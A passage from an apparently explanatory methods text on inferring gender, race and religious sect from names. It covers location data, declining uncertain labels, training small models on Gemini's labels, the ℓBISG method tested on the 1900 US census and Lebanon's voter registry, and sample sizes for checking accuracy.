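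Location improves accuracy more when the name is less informative. Dasanaike found that Gemini 3.0 Flash was 69.7 percent accurate on Florida voters with the surname alone and 76.0 percent with the surname and county. Adding the county to the full name raised its accuracy by only about one point. For DeepSeek-V4, adding the county raised accuracy by less than a point with surnames and lowered it slightly with full names.

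When location data is missing, surnames can partly make up for it. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the first names and surnames of 13 million Yahoo users. It was only 1.1 percent more accurate than a similar network that used first names alone, but the advantage grew to about 10 percent for first names that men and women share fairly evenly. Adding surnames therefore helps much more than the average suggests when a corpus has many such names.

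Adding a place can also backfire, as the country setting in the gender services sometimes did.

### Declining uncertain names

A classifier can also decline to label names when it is unsure. In the invented example, if the register model declined all 4,000 names it had not seen in training, its conditional accuracy would rise from 79 to 90 percent, but its coverage would fall to 60 percent and its total accuracy to 54 percent. This would not prevent the errors on people called Andrea, because the model is confident in its wrong label for them. Declining therefore helps most with covariate shift, provided that the model is less confident about unfamiliar names.

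A second tool may not label many of the names that the first one misses. In the Chinese test by Pipal and colleagues, Genderize.io could not label 2,069 of the 10,000 names. Gemini labelled 25.9 percent of these, and 87.7 percent of its labels matched the majority gender. Haiku labelled only 4.2 percent.

Names that a classifier declines to label can also bias an estimate, as they did with the age gap among North Carolina voters. A researcher can use a small labelled sample that includes some of these names to check whether the people who have them differ from the rest.

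### Labelling some of the target names

Labels from the target corpus address all three kinds of shift, since they show which names occur there, which groups those names indicate and how large each group is. To test whether a language model could supply such labels, Dasanaike had Gemini 3.0 Flash label about 1,200 Florida voters for a few cents. He then used the labels to train Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer. The small model's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 75.7 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for Gemini.

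The smaller model's gain overstates how much it improved at classifying names. Its accuracy before training was below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four groups, so it probably failed to return a usable category for most names, and part of what it learned was how to answer. The larger Qwen3-4B, which could already do the task, improved from 72.0 to 78.7 percent. The table gives both models' results in percent.

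| Population | Model | Before training | Trained on Gemini's labels | Trained on true labels | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.3 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 83.3 |
| Florida | Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| North Carolina | Qwen3-0.6B | 18.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| North Carolina | Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| Lebanon | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 76.0 |
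| Lebanon | Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 76.0 |

The small models did no better overall when trained on true labels than on Gemini's, which suggests that having few examples limited them more than label errors did. The American scores are all multiples of one three-hundredth, so the test samples probably had 300 voters each. At that size, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. In Lebanon, both small models scored far below Gemini, perhaps because 1,200 names are too few to cover the surnames of seven sects.

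Labels from a language model can train a classifier, but the classifier will repeat the language model's errors, so measuring its accuracy takes labels from another source. Dasanaike used a language-model agent with web access to check Gemini's labels for 108 local officials. The agent found a published race for 105 of them, and Gemini's label matched it for 103. The agent also flagged four officials whose hand-coded labels in the original data were wrong. This check works for people with a public profile but would rarely help with ordinary voters.

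### Replacing name tables with name lists

Many populations have neither a labelled sample nor a table of how common each name is in each group. Chasalow and colleagues designed ℓBISG for such cases. Its main form needs the lists of typical names described earlier and each group's share of the population in every neighbourhood or district.

A small network scores how likely each name is to be on each list, and names with similar scores form a cluster. The method then works out each cluster's make-up from where people with those names live. For a cluster b, a group r and a place g:

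P(b | g) = Σ P(b | r) × P(r | g)

The sum runs over all groups. The researcher can count P(b | g), the share of people in each place whose names are in the cluster, and gets P(r | g) from a census. Only P(b | r), the share of each group's members whose names are in the cluster, is unknown.

For example, suppose that a cluster contains 9 percent of people in a district that is 10 percent Hispanic, and 33 percent of people in a district that is half Hispanic. If h and n are the cluster's shares among Hispanic and other people:

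0.1h + 0.9n = 9

0.5h + 0.5n = 33

The solution is h = 63 and n = 3. By Bayes' rule, a person whose name is in this cluster has a 6.3 ÷ (6.3 + 2.7) = 70 percent probability of being Hispanic in the first district and a 95 percent probability in the second. With many districts, the method uses regression to find the best-fitting solution.

The method assumes that a group's members are equally likely to have names in the cluster wherever they live. This is a weaker assumption than BISG's, because the mix of Mexican and Cuban surnames can vary between counties as long as both fall in the same cluster. A poor list of names makes the predictions less informative, but the list's quality can be estimated from the same geographic data. In Florida, only 17 percent of voters with a surname on the language model's Asian list were Asian, and the method estimated this figure correctly without using any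 individual's race. The method's predictions nearly matched BISG's for White voters in Florida and North Carolina and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but were worse for Black and Asian voters.

Chasalow and colleagues then tested the method on two populations that lack the tables BISG needs. The first was the full US census of 1900, with 75.8 million records. Its published tables give the number of Asian residents in each county but do not separate Chinese from Japanese people. The method estimates a county's Chinese share by multiplying the share of residents whose surname is on the Chinese list by a constant, which accounts for Chinese people whose names are not listed. If the list covers half of the group, the constant is about 2. The method estimates the Japanese share in the same way, and it chooses the two constants so that the estimated shares add up as closely as possible to the published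 Asian share across all counties.

This step assumes that nobody outside a group has a name on its list. But 81 percent of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were not Asian, because spellings such as Law, Hay and Fay are also English, Scottish or German surnames. Still, only 0.4 percent of non-Asian Americans had such a name, and the estimated county shares had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares.

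The table shows how well the method then identified individuals. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | Estimated county shares alone | Method with estimated shares | Method with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The method's highest probabilities were too high. Of the people it gave about a 97 percent probability of being Japanese, 73 percent were Japanese. Its estimates for groups were more useful. Its error in the share of Chinese workers with high-status occupations was 8.8 percentage points per county, compared with 20.9 points using the estimated county shares alone.

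The second test used the records of 3.7 million people in Lebanon's voter registry. Lebanon has held no census since 1932, so the researchers took each sect's share of each town and village from the registry itself. This test was less demanding than the American one, because a researcher without the registry would need another source for these shares.

Most Lebanese towns and villages are dominated by one sect, so location alone predicted sect well, and adding names helped most for small or scattered groups. With names, average precision for the Armenian Orthodox rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Average precision was above 0.94 for Shia, Sunni and Druze voters but only 0.55 for Greek Catholics. When the researchers estimated the share of young adults in each sect by district, including names cut the average error from 5.9 to 1.9 points.

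### How many names to check

Each of these remedies needs a check on the target corpus. If a researcher draws n people at random, labels them reliably and finds that the classifier is right for a share p, the 95 percent margin of error is:

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Solving for n gives the sample needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

For a classifier that is about 90 percent accurate and a margin of error of 3 points, the required sample size is n = 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or 385 people. The size of the target corpus hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

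| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |

A researcher who does not know what accuracy to expect can use the bottom row, which is the worst case. For ethnicolr's accuracy of 74.6 percent, the formula gives a margin of 5.7 points, close to the margin of about 5.8 that Pipal and colleagues calculated by resampling their 224 political scientists.

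These numbers count only the people whom the score describes. For conditional accuracy, those are the people whose names the classifier labels, so a classifier that labels half of the names needs a sample twice as large. For recall, they are the members of the group. In a population that is 3 percent Asian, a random sample of 385 would include about 12 Asian people, and if the classifier found 90 percent of them, the margin of error would be 17 points.

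Since nobody knows in advance who is Asian, the researcher can instead sample more heavily from the names that the classifier labels Asian. If the sample includes one in 10 of these and one in 100 of the rest, each person in the first group counts as 10 people and each person in the second as 100. Without these weights, the accuracy figure would describe the sample and not the population. The simple formula for the margin of error doesn't work for weighted data, and resampling is an easier way to find it.

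The formula is also unreliable when the classifier makes almost no errors. If the classifier labels all 300 people in a sample correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a classifier with a 1 percent error rate would label all 300 correctly about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the sample shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent.
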